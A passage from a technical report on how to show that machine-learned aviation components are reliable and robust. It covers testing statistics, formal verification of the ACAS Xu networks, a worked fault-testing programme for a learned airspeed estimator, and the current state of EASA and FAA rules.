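Littlewood and colleagues also found that using what is known about the old system as the starting point for assessing the new one gives overoptimistic results, even if the new system is certain to be better. For example, suppose an old model is equally likely to have a failure probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If it passes 100 tests, the worse value is practically ruled out, and the expected failure probability is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose retraining improves the worse value to 1 in 100 and leaves the better one unchanged. A model with the worse value now has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests,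 so the expected failure probability after a pass is about 0.36 percent. Using the old model's starting values would still give 0.1 percent, which is too low because the retrained model's remaining faults are harder to find by testing.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the strictest safety targets. They wrote about conventional software, but most of their argument depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, so it also applies to neural networks.

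Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. If ten copies ran continuously, the first failure would be expected after about 114,000 years.

Finding and correcting errors does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults show up early, so each later repair takes longer and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

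Another idea is to have three separate teams each write a version of the program, then take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

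Experiments contradict the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Neural networks trained on similar images are likely to share errors for the same reason.

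A test that finds no shared failures between two versions is weak evidence that they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years (about 876,000 hours) would probably find no shared failure, yet shared failures would be about 1,000 times more common than if the versions failed independently.

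### Lowering the demand on one component

Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest when a single component has to meet the whole target, which designers can often avoid. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Littlewood reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that its software-based primary part had to fail no more than once in 1,000. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure, compared with 30 million for the full target. If the two parts failed independently, a separate backup would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

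Aircraft designers can use a monitor in a similar way. If the monitor misses only one in 10,000 of a model's dangerous outputs, the model can produce one such output every 100,000 hours and the combination still meets the limit of one per billion hours. The model would then need 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which a fleet could collect in weeks by running the model without letting it control anything.

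The monitor's figure needs evidence too. Engineers would have to test the monitor on about 30,000 independent dangerous outputs, and it would have to catch them all. A model that produced one every 100,000 hours would take 3 billion hours to produce that many. Engineers therefore have to create dangerous cases artificially, but the monitor may behave differently in real ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* says that using different redundant channels makes a system more dependable but does not make its reliability easier to assess.

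A simple backup may offer a way around this problem. Suppose a complex channel fails with probability p on each demand, and the simple channel has probability q of containing any fault. If the simple channel is fault-free, the pair never fails. At worst, a faulty one fails whenever the complex channel does, so the pair's failure probability is at most pq. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this bound is one in 100,000. Popov examines such arguments critically in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*.

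The value of q is a judgement about the design, and it covers only faults in the channel itself, not false sensor readings. The argument for relying on a backup is therefore convincing when the backup uses different sensors and can be checked completely, but much weaker when the backup is another network using the same sensors.

Specialists also disagree about whether software should be assigned a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners think such figures invite self-deception, while others defend certification based on good development practice on the grounds that the figures can't be proved. Littlewood and Strigini themselves think a probability is useful even when it shows how little confidence the evidence supports. A good development record helps less than one might expect. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded and nothing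 else is known about the method, the probability that the next will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent.

### From a safety target to model accuracy

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center expects regulators to require numerical failure targets for learned components, although they do not require them for conventional software. Pai shows how to derive such targets for a system that uses a neural network to look for No Entry signs in camera images and warns pilots about restricted areas while they taxi.

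Pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the warning as minor and allows up to one per 1,000 flight hours. The network's share of this limit, adjusted for the expected number of signs and the length of a flight, is a missed sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The system collects 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

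Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, or one-quarter of the limit. The value of p could rise to about 0.124 before the system exceeded the limit. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10 percent of images, a far easier target than the 0.02 percent it would need if it had only one image.

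The allowed miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. An earlier study of the same system required only five detections and allowed the network to miss 19 percent of images. Pai's formula gives about 17.7 percent for that rule. Requiring fewer detections would also make it easier for a few false ones to trigger a warning, but Pai leaves false detections to future work.

Pai also estimates how many test images developers need. To measure the miss rate to within 0.012, with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, they need at least

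η = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

independent images. Twelve pictures of one sign do not count as 12 independent images.

### When errors persist from image to image

A faded sign in the first image is still faded in the next, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. The following calculations compare three networks that all miss 10 percent of images on average:

| Pattern of errors | Signs the system misses | Compared with the limit |
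|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 0.005% | One-quarter |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, other errors independent | 1% | 50 times |
| 10% of signs missed in every image, no other errors | 10% | 500 times |

All three meet the per-image requirement, but only the first meets the safety target. Average accuracy per image therefore cannot replace a failure probability per taxi operation or flight.

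The assumption of independence would produce absurd results for more dangerous functions. By Pai's formula, a network that missed 2 percent of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. No developer could reasonably claim that miss rate from 98 percent accuracy, because a single faded sign in a billion could cause the system to fail.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and assumes they are independent only to set the requirements. Verification must use realistic image sequences, and the requirements include the limit for a whole taxi operation. Developers could test that limit directly with about 15,000 encounters with signs, none of them missed. Each encounter counts once, however many images it contains, and the encounters should cover different airports, signs and weather.

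The analysis also assumes that the camera works normally and that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign. The safety assessment would need to account separately for a scratched window or faulty camera. Pai argues that the operational design domain (ODD) should include such abnormal inputs and suggests reserving part of the permitted error rate for them.

### What formal verification proves

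Testing checks individual inputs, but formal verification can cover every input in a defined range. An engineer states the range and a property the output must always have. A program then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample.

A tiny network shows how this works. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. A quick method calculates limits for each part separately. The first part is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y could be as high as 1, and the proof fails.

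A more exact method splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. For x below 0.5, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x. From 0.5 upwards, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the property is true for every x in the range.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. If 300 ReLU units could each be on or off, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Verification programs avoid checking most of them individually by proving that many units cannot switch within the chosen range, or that whole groups of cases satisfy the property.

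### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known example is the set of 45 small networks that imitate the decision tables of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. In 2017, the verification program Reluplex checked ten safety properties of these early networks. One property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within specified ranges of distance, angle and speed.

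Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first program of its type built for deep neural networks. It showed that formal verification could work on small networks, but the computing time grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a later comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that none was both complete (always able to reach an answer) and able to handle large networks.

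Checking ten properties does not show that the networks give the right advice everywhere. An earlier study of safety nets, which store corrections for a network's errors, tried to get closer to showing this for part of ACAS Xu. The researchers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice matched the original table's throughout each box. They used a fast method first, then slower ones for the boxes it could not decide. If they could not prove a match, the system used the table's advice for that box.

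These proofs cover the space between grid points, unlike the check by Christensen and colleagues described earlier. But the researchers fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only a time to closest approach of zero. Even a complete proof would show only that the network matched the table, which could itself contain a mistake.

Researchers now compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describe standard formats for the networks and properties, and tests on computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives scalability and speed as the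 main points of comparison. A good result shows that a program can solve difficult verification problems quickly, but it does not show whether those problems include the properties an aircraft needs.

Littlewood and Strigini identified two limits of any proof. The proof, or the software that produced it, may contain an error. More fundamentally, the proof covers only a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may leave out something important. In 2011 they criticised the lack of data on how often supposedly proved properties turn out to be false.

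### Small pixel changes and physical faults

Many proofs for image networks allow each pixel to change by a small amount, perhaps two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This can cover slight camera noise. Fog changes an image much more. If fog of brightness F contributes a share a of the light, a pixel of brightness P becomes

P′ = (1 − a)P + aF.

With P = 40, F = 200 and a = 0.3, the new brightness is 88, a change of 48 steps.

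If engineers allowed every pixel's brightness to change by up to 48 steps, the range would include impossible images. For example, runway markings with a brightness of 150 and asphalt with a brightness of 80 could both become 115, making the markings invisible. No network could find them, so the proof would fail even for a network that worked well in real fog.

Varying the amount of fog makes more sense. Engineers can place the fog formula in front of the network and seek a proof that covers every fog amount a between 0 and 0.3. The proof then has one unknown instead of thousands, and all the pixels change together as they would in uniform fog. The result still applies only to the original image and this formula. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so modelling it requires a better formula and the distance to each object.

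An ash cloud would be harder to represent, because ash scratches the camera window and the scratches scatter sunlight differently as the aircraft turns. The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes changes to individual pixels from changes to the domain, objects, scene or whole scenario. A proof for one level does not automatically cover another.

A proof that allowed for errors of two knots would cover ordinary noise but not a blocked pitot probe like the one in the earlier example, which read 308 knots when the correct value was 242. If engineers widened the range to include an error of 66 knots, they would also have to define the right response. Reducing thrust may be right if the aircraft is actually flying at 308 knots, but not if it is flying at 242. If all the other inputs were identical, no network could respond correctly in both cases.

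Engineers could still prove a limit on the harm. They might show that, for every airspeed reading from 0 to 400 knots, the model never changes the commanded pitch by more than one degree per second. But if the model kept changing the pitch in the same direction at that rate, the total change would reach ten degrees after ten seconds.

To rule that out, the proof has to include the aircraft's motion over time. Reachability analysis calculates all the states an aircraft could reach through successive decisions. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have used it to prove avoidance properties for simplified collision-avoidance systems. For a blocked probe, the calculation would also have to include the trapped pressure and its effect on every later reading.

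## What should a robustness test programme contain, and what do regulators ask for?

Proofs and failure counts are only useful if engineers have described the conditions a model must handle and the faults that may occur. A test programme specifies both. One example is a programme for a learned estimator that computes an airliner's airspeed without using the pitot probes. Its inputs are satellite ground speed, acceleration, attitude, angle of attack, weight and flap position. If the probes differ from its estimate by more than 10 knots for three seconds, it raises an alarm and supplies its own value instead. It can do harm by missing a false reading or by rejecting a correct one. The programme below is illustrative, and no authority prescribes these exact steps.

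### Operating conditions and credible faults

Engineers start with the operational design domain (ODD). For the estimator, this might cover one aircraft type, altitudes from sea level to 41,000 feet, every flap setting and wind changes of up to 0.5 knots per second. The ODD must also state which sensors may be faulty. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), engineers must also use it to select, collect and prepare the data. If the ODD includes iced vanes, they therefore need data on them or a documented reason to rely on simulation.

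Engineers should write down the required response to each sensor state before they run any tests, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the model does. If ice blocks all three pitot probes and everything else works, the estimator has to supply an airspeed. If jamming also removes the satellite signal, the estimator might continue for a few minutes with speed from the inertial unit. If the vanes freeze too, the right response may be to declare the estimate invalid, so that the crew use the pitch and thrust settings in their manuals.

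A fault is credible if it has happened in service, physics allows it, or a failure analysis predicts it. Incident records alone are not enough to identify credible faults, because they contain only the faults that somebody noticed.

### Fault models

Some faults, such as frozen or drifting readings, are easy to simulate. A sealed pitot probe is harder, because its false airspeed changes with altitude. Testers have to recalculate the error continuously and cannot copy it from one flight to another.

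A partly blocked probe responds late. A simple model of the pressure p inside it is

dp/dt = (pₜ − p)/τ,

where pₜ is the true total pressure and τ measures how slowly air gets through. A very small τ describes a healthy probe and a very large one a sealed probe. Suppose τ is 20 seconds and the aircraft slows steadily from 210 to 150 knots in one minute of level flight. The probe would still show about 170 knots at the end, and the crew would believe they had 20 knots more than they did.

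Testers can replay recorded flights with these errors added, but the recorded aircraft does not react to them. In the climb described earlier, a sealed probe's reading rose by about 0.5 knots per second. In a replay, the reading would be 10 knots above the true speed after 20 seconds. In a simulation where the autopilot responds to the false reading, the aircraft might also slow by 1 knot per second. The difference would then reach 10 knots after about seven seconds, by which time the aircraft would have lost about seven knots of real speed. Replays are therefore suitable for testing false alarms on real flights, but tests of recovery need a simulator that feeds the estimator's output back to the aircraft.

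Engineers can check their fault models against incidents, for example by building the models without the data from one accident and then seeing whether any simulated fault resembles the flight recorder data. The air data accidents described earlier involved conventional software, but their sensor readings can still be used for this check.

### Held-out aircraft, regions and events

Engineers should keep all flights by some aircraft out of the training data. Splitting the data by flight is not enough, because flights by the same aircraft share its calibration errors. Engineers should also hold out a region, such as the tropics, and certain events, such as encounters with wind shear. Testing each of these separately, rather than changing everything in one test, makes the cause of a poor result easier to identify.

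The number of held-out aircraft matters more than the number of flights. If one aircraft in ten has an unusual probe installation that confuses the estimator, a test on six aircraft has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of including none of them. Developers would need 29 aircraft to reduce that chance below 5 percent.

Developers can use the held-out data fairly only once. If they see the results, retrain the estimator and test it again on the same flights, they have begun to fit it to those flights. An independent team could keep several sealed test sets and release one for each new version.

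### Faults in combination

An estimator can pass every test with a single fault and fail when two occur together, because it uses one input to expose an error in another. Suppose the estimator assumes a steady wind and relies mainly on ground speed:

| Situation | Error in probe reading | Error in estimate | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked probes | +30 knots | 0 | 30 knots |
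| False ground speed | 0 | +30 knots | 30 knots |
| Both | +30 knots | +30 knots | 0 |

The first two cases trigger an alarm, although in the second the estimator wrongly identifies the probes as faulty. The third triggers no alarm, even though both speeds are wrong. Exactly equal errors would be unusual, but two errors in the same direction can keep the difference under 10 knots for a long time.

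A test programme should start with combinations of faults that share a cause, such as ice or spoofing. It should also test combinations of independent faults if one of them is common. Suppose one flight in 100,000 has blocked probes. Where interference affects 27 percent of flights, as it did over the Baltic region in April 2025, both would occur on about one flight in 370,000. That is far too often to ignore in a function whose failure could be hazardous.

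The combinations should also include harmless conditions, because a fault that begins during a strong wind change is harder to recognise than the same fault in calm air. NADIR's robustness cases, which contain no faults, could provide the background for such tests.

### Fewer runs through designed sampling

Suppose engineers vary six factors: probe condition, vane condition, satellite signal condition, phase of flight, wind, and how quickly the fault grows. With five settings for each, testing every combination would take 5⁶, or 15,625, runs, but 25 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings from different factors at least once.

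To construct the runs, engineers number the settings of each factor from 0 to 4 and choose two numbers, a and b, in the same range. The six factors then take the settings

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b,

where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. For a = 2 and b = 3, the settings are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. There are 25 possible choices of a and b. Across these runs, any two factors go through all 25 combinations of their settings exactly once.

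The plan needs few runs because it leaves out most combinations of three or more settings. Any three factors have 125 combinations, and the 25 runs include only one-fifth of them. If a failure occurs only when blocked probes, frozen vanes and a descent coincide, the plan has only a 20 percent chance of including that combination. A similar plan with 125 runs includes every combination of three settings, but not every combination of four.

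Testing one value of a setting does not cover the whole range that value represents. On Qantas flight 72, conventional software pitched the aircraft down when a second spike in sensor data arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. A test plan with spikes spaced 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds apart could have missed that weakness unless the spikes were long. Engineers also have to remove impossible test runs, such as those with landing flaps at 41,000 feet, and then add new runs for any other pairs of settings that only the removed runs covered.

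After the planned runs, a search program can look for worse cases. It starts from the run in which the aircraft came closest to a stall, changes the settings slightly, and keeps any change that brings the aircraft closer still. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but because the search selects bad cases, the share that fail doesn't measure how often the estimator would fail in service.

### Tests on the aircraft's own computer

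A model can behave differently on the aircraft's computer than it did during development. The computer may store numbers with fewer bits, receive sensor messages late or take too long to calculate. If it stored the final estimate in eight bits over a range of 0 to 400 knots, each step would be about 1.6 knots. This might be acceptable on a display but make slow drift harder for a monitor to detect.

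Engineers should therefore run the same inputs on both computers and compare every output. They should also delay and reorder messages and interrupt the power. Bit-error tests belong at this stage because their results depend on how the computer stores the weights.

Testers can simulate blocked probes on an airliner in flight without blocking the real ones. They leave the real data connected to the flight controls and send a falsified copy to the estimator, whose output goes only to a recorder. This tests the estimator with real turbulence and real delays, although the aircraft still does not respond to the estimator's mistakes.

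### Measures and pass conditions

Engineers need to measure the share of faults missed, the number of false alarms per flight hour, the time to detection and the quality of the recovery, most of which an average error in knots would hide. For recovery, they measure the accuracy of the substitute speed and check whether the estimator returns to using the probes once they work again.

The permitted detection time should depend on how soon the aircraft would be in danger. Suppose the aircraft starts 40 knots above the speed at which the stall warning sounds and slows by 1 knot per second. It would reach that speed in 40 seconds, so if the crew need 10 seconds to respond, the alarm must come within 30 seconds. The 10-second response time is an assumption, and airline crews would have to test it in a simulator. EASA cautions that just putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

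The pass conditions below are illustrative. A real programme would derive them from the safety assessment of its own aircraft.

| Fault or condition | How testers inject it | Measure | Illustrative pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe drops to 90 knots | Change one channel in replayed flights | Missed detections | None in 300 independent cases |
| All three probes trap pressure in a climb | Recalculate readings from simulated altitude | Time to detection | Alarm within 30 seconds |
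| All three probes drift by 0.1 knots per second | Add the same growing error to each | Error when the alarm sounds | Below 15 knots |
| Probes and vanes ice over together | Freeze or block both in the simulator | Accuracy of the substitute speed | Within 10 knots, or declared invalid |
| Spoofed satellite signal | Change position, ground speed, wind and time together | Rejection of healthy probes | None in 300 independent cases |
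| Wind changes by 90 knots in 190 seconds | Fly the wind profile with healthy sensors | False alarms | None |
| Repeated short spikes | Vary their size, length and spacing | Largest jump in the output | Below 5 knots |
| One flipped bit in a weight | Change memory on the aircraft's computer | Undetected wrong outputs | None; error corrected or reported within one second |
| Blocked probes clear | End the fault during the run | Return to measured speed | Within 60 seconds, without switching back and forth |

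No misses in 300 independent cases would support a claim that the estimator misses fewer than 1 percent of such faults, for the statistical reasons explained earlier. Engineers then have to combine the miss rates with how common each fault is. Suppose one fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and the estimator misses 1 percent of cases. Another occurs once in 10 million hours and the estimator misses half. Together they give

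10⁻⁵ × 0.01 + 10⁻⁷ × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

missed faults per hour. The common fault contributes two-thirds of the total, even though the estimator handles it far better.

A test programme should set a separate limit on false alarms. One per 10,000 flight hours would mean 300 a year in a fleet that flies 3 million hours annually. Engineers would need about 30,000 hours of representative, fault-free flight without an alarm to support even that rate.

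### Monitoring in service

Conditions can change after approval. The airline may open a new route or fit a different type of probe, and the aircraft's wings get dirtier and its sensors older. The estimator can record the difference between its estimate and the probes' reading on every flight, and analysts can look for a shift in the average. If the average difference per flight usually varies by about 2 knots, the mean of 400 independent flights has a typical error of 2/√400, or 0.1 knots, so a shift of half a knot would be easy to see.

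Missed faults are harder to find because they cause no alarm. To find them, analysts would have to recalculate the airspeed from other recordings and weather data after at least a sample of flights, and compare the results with crew reports. The airline and manufacturer should also agree in advance how many errors would lead them to switch the estimator off.

### MLEAP on robustness

The EU-funded MLEAP project was tasked with finding "concrete means of compliance", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report. The project's three topics were data set quality, generalisation and robustness. The robustness work covered both the learning algorithm and the trained model, which need different tests.

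Developers can test the algorithm by training five estimators, each on data that leaves out a different fifth of the aircraft, and giving all five the same faults. If four estimate 242 knots with blocked probes and one estimates 225, small changes in the training data have a large effect on the result. All five might still be equally accurate on ordinary flights. Developers test the trained model by keeping it fixed and changing its inputs.

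The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes small input changes from changes to the whole scenario. This distinction applies to airspeed too, so two knots of noise, a blocked probe and a flight through severe icing need separate tests. A developer who uses one of the consortium's methods still has to justify the method and the pass condition to EASA.

### What EASA asks for

EASA has published concept papers on learned systems, which describe what it expects to require, and notices of proposed amendment (NPAs), which contain draft rules. Neither is legally binding.

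Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It lists data completeness and representativeness, robustness, and the absence of unintended behaviour among the challenges for applicants. The paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but it can still affect a project because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item like the one for Daedalean.

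EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and cover EASA's Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (cooperation between people and machines). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's explanation that systems are classified first by their level of authority, and that their safety impact then adjusts how much evidence they need.

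The airspeed estimator would probably be Level 1 if it only showed the crew a second speed, and Level 2 if it automatically replaced the probe readings while the crew supervised. The Level 2 version needs stronger evidence on false alarms because it can replace a correct reading.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead to limit the uncertainty. The declared domain partly replaces tracing behaviour to requirements. The post also mentions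 "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. For the estimator, this could mean computing airspeeds during airline flights without anyone using the results.

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities gives a compact outline of its expectations. The right-hand column below lists what that outline leaves open:

| Part of the programme | What EASA asks about or expects | What the applicant still has to settle |
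|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The limits of intended use, and what the system should not be used for | Which parameters and sensor faults to include, and in what format |
| Data | Controls on collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness | How many aircraft, regions and faults are enough |
| Robustness | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, linked to the safety assessment | Fault models, combinations and pass conditions |
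| Monitoring | Ways to detect declining performance, data drift, cyber threats and incidents | Which values to record, and when to stop using the system |

The outline and the programme agree on the kinds of evidence needed. Most of the difficult engineering choices are on the right, where two competent teams could reach different answers. An applicant could test only single faults and claim to have covered abnormal conditions. The authority would have to notice that combinations of faults were missing, and the outline contains no number it could cite to prove it.

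EASA also says that an approved organisation using an AI tool in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, unless all its output is checked independently. This requirement is easy to overlook in the worked programme. A learned program that labels flights as healthy, for instance, would need its own evidence unless people or other software verified every label.

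None of these rules is final. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. As of October 2026, neither that proposal nor a final decision appears to be public.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

Applicants may get more detail from an industry standard. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a US engineering standards organisation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their draft standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that contain machine learning, both on aircraft and on the ground.

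The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Companion reports on human factors and information security have the same target. Reports on use cases, supporting information and gaps in the treatment of reinforcement learning are due by June 2027.

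The delay also affects EASA, which planned in Issue 02 to complete its accepted ways of showing compliance using MLEAP, certification projects and this standard. Until then, developers of an airspeed estimator have to agree the details with the authority case by case. The use-case report could be especially helpful to them, because worked examples show how much evidence others consider sufficient.

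The FAA has no equivalent set of detailed specifications for learned systems. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan of work and sets no test requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. The existing rules on failure conditions still apply, and certification already covers how conventional software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. The FAA can set extra conditions for a new design in an issue paper, as it did for Daedalean.

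American researchers have looked for a basis for assessing learned components. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluates current verification and validation methods. Other research uses three "overarching properties" instead of a long list of required activities. Engineers have to show that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. For the estimator, the fault tests would mainly support the second claim. The third is harder to show, because engineers cannot identify which parts of a neural network are unnecessary for estimating airspeed.

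### Cost, feasibility and the case for strict evidence

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that aviation companies are weighing whether the cost of complying with EASA's framework could slow development or make them less competitive. It cites experts who expect that adapting will require significant investment. These concerns are plausible, especially for small companies, but there seems to be no published estimate of the cost of a full programme for a learned airspeed function.

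Collecting flights from enough aircraft, validating the fault models and having independent specialists review the results are likely to cost more than computing time. Testing the 125 combined faults on 200 held-out flights would take 25,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that is about 4,200 hours of simulated flight, which 100 computers running in real time could finish in less than two days. A single copy of the aircraft's own computer would need almost six months, so engineers would probably repeat only a selection of the runs on it. They would also have to repeat many of the tests for each new version.

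EASA addresses the cost problem through proportionality, which means matching the effort to the risk and the reliance placed on the system. This would allow a cheaper programme for a function that only gives the crew extra information. EASA also insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. This is well justified for the airspeed estimator, because its developers choose both the faults to test and the pass conditions, and ordinary flights would reveal little about a mistake in either.

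Strict requirements can have a safety cost as well. If they keep a useful estimator out of service, aircraft remain exposed to blocked probes that agree on a false speed. Suppose such faults cause one accident in 100 million flight hours, and an estimator would prevent 90 percent of them. It also raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours. If one false alarm in a million led to an accident, the total rate would fall from 10⁻⁸ to about

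10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

per hour. If one false alarm in 10,000 led to an accident, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the aircraft would be slightly less safe than without the estimator.

Proposed Issue 03 would allow credit for such benefits, according to the blog post. A system shown to improve overall safety could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The calculation above shows that much would depend on how crews handle false alarms, which a developer may know only from a few dozen simulator sessions. The case for reduced evidence is therefore stronger for an estimator that shows a second speed beside the probe readings than for one that removes those readings automatically.
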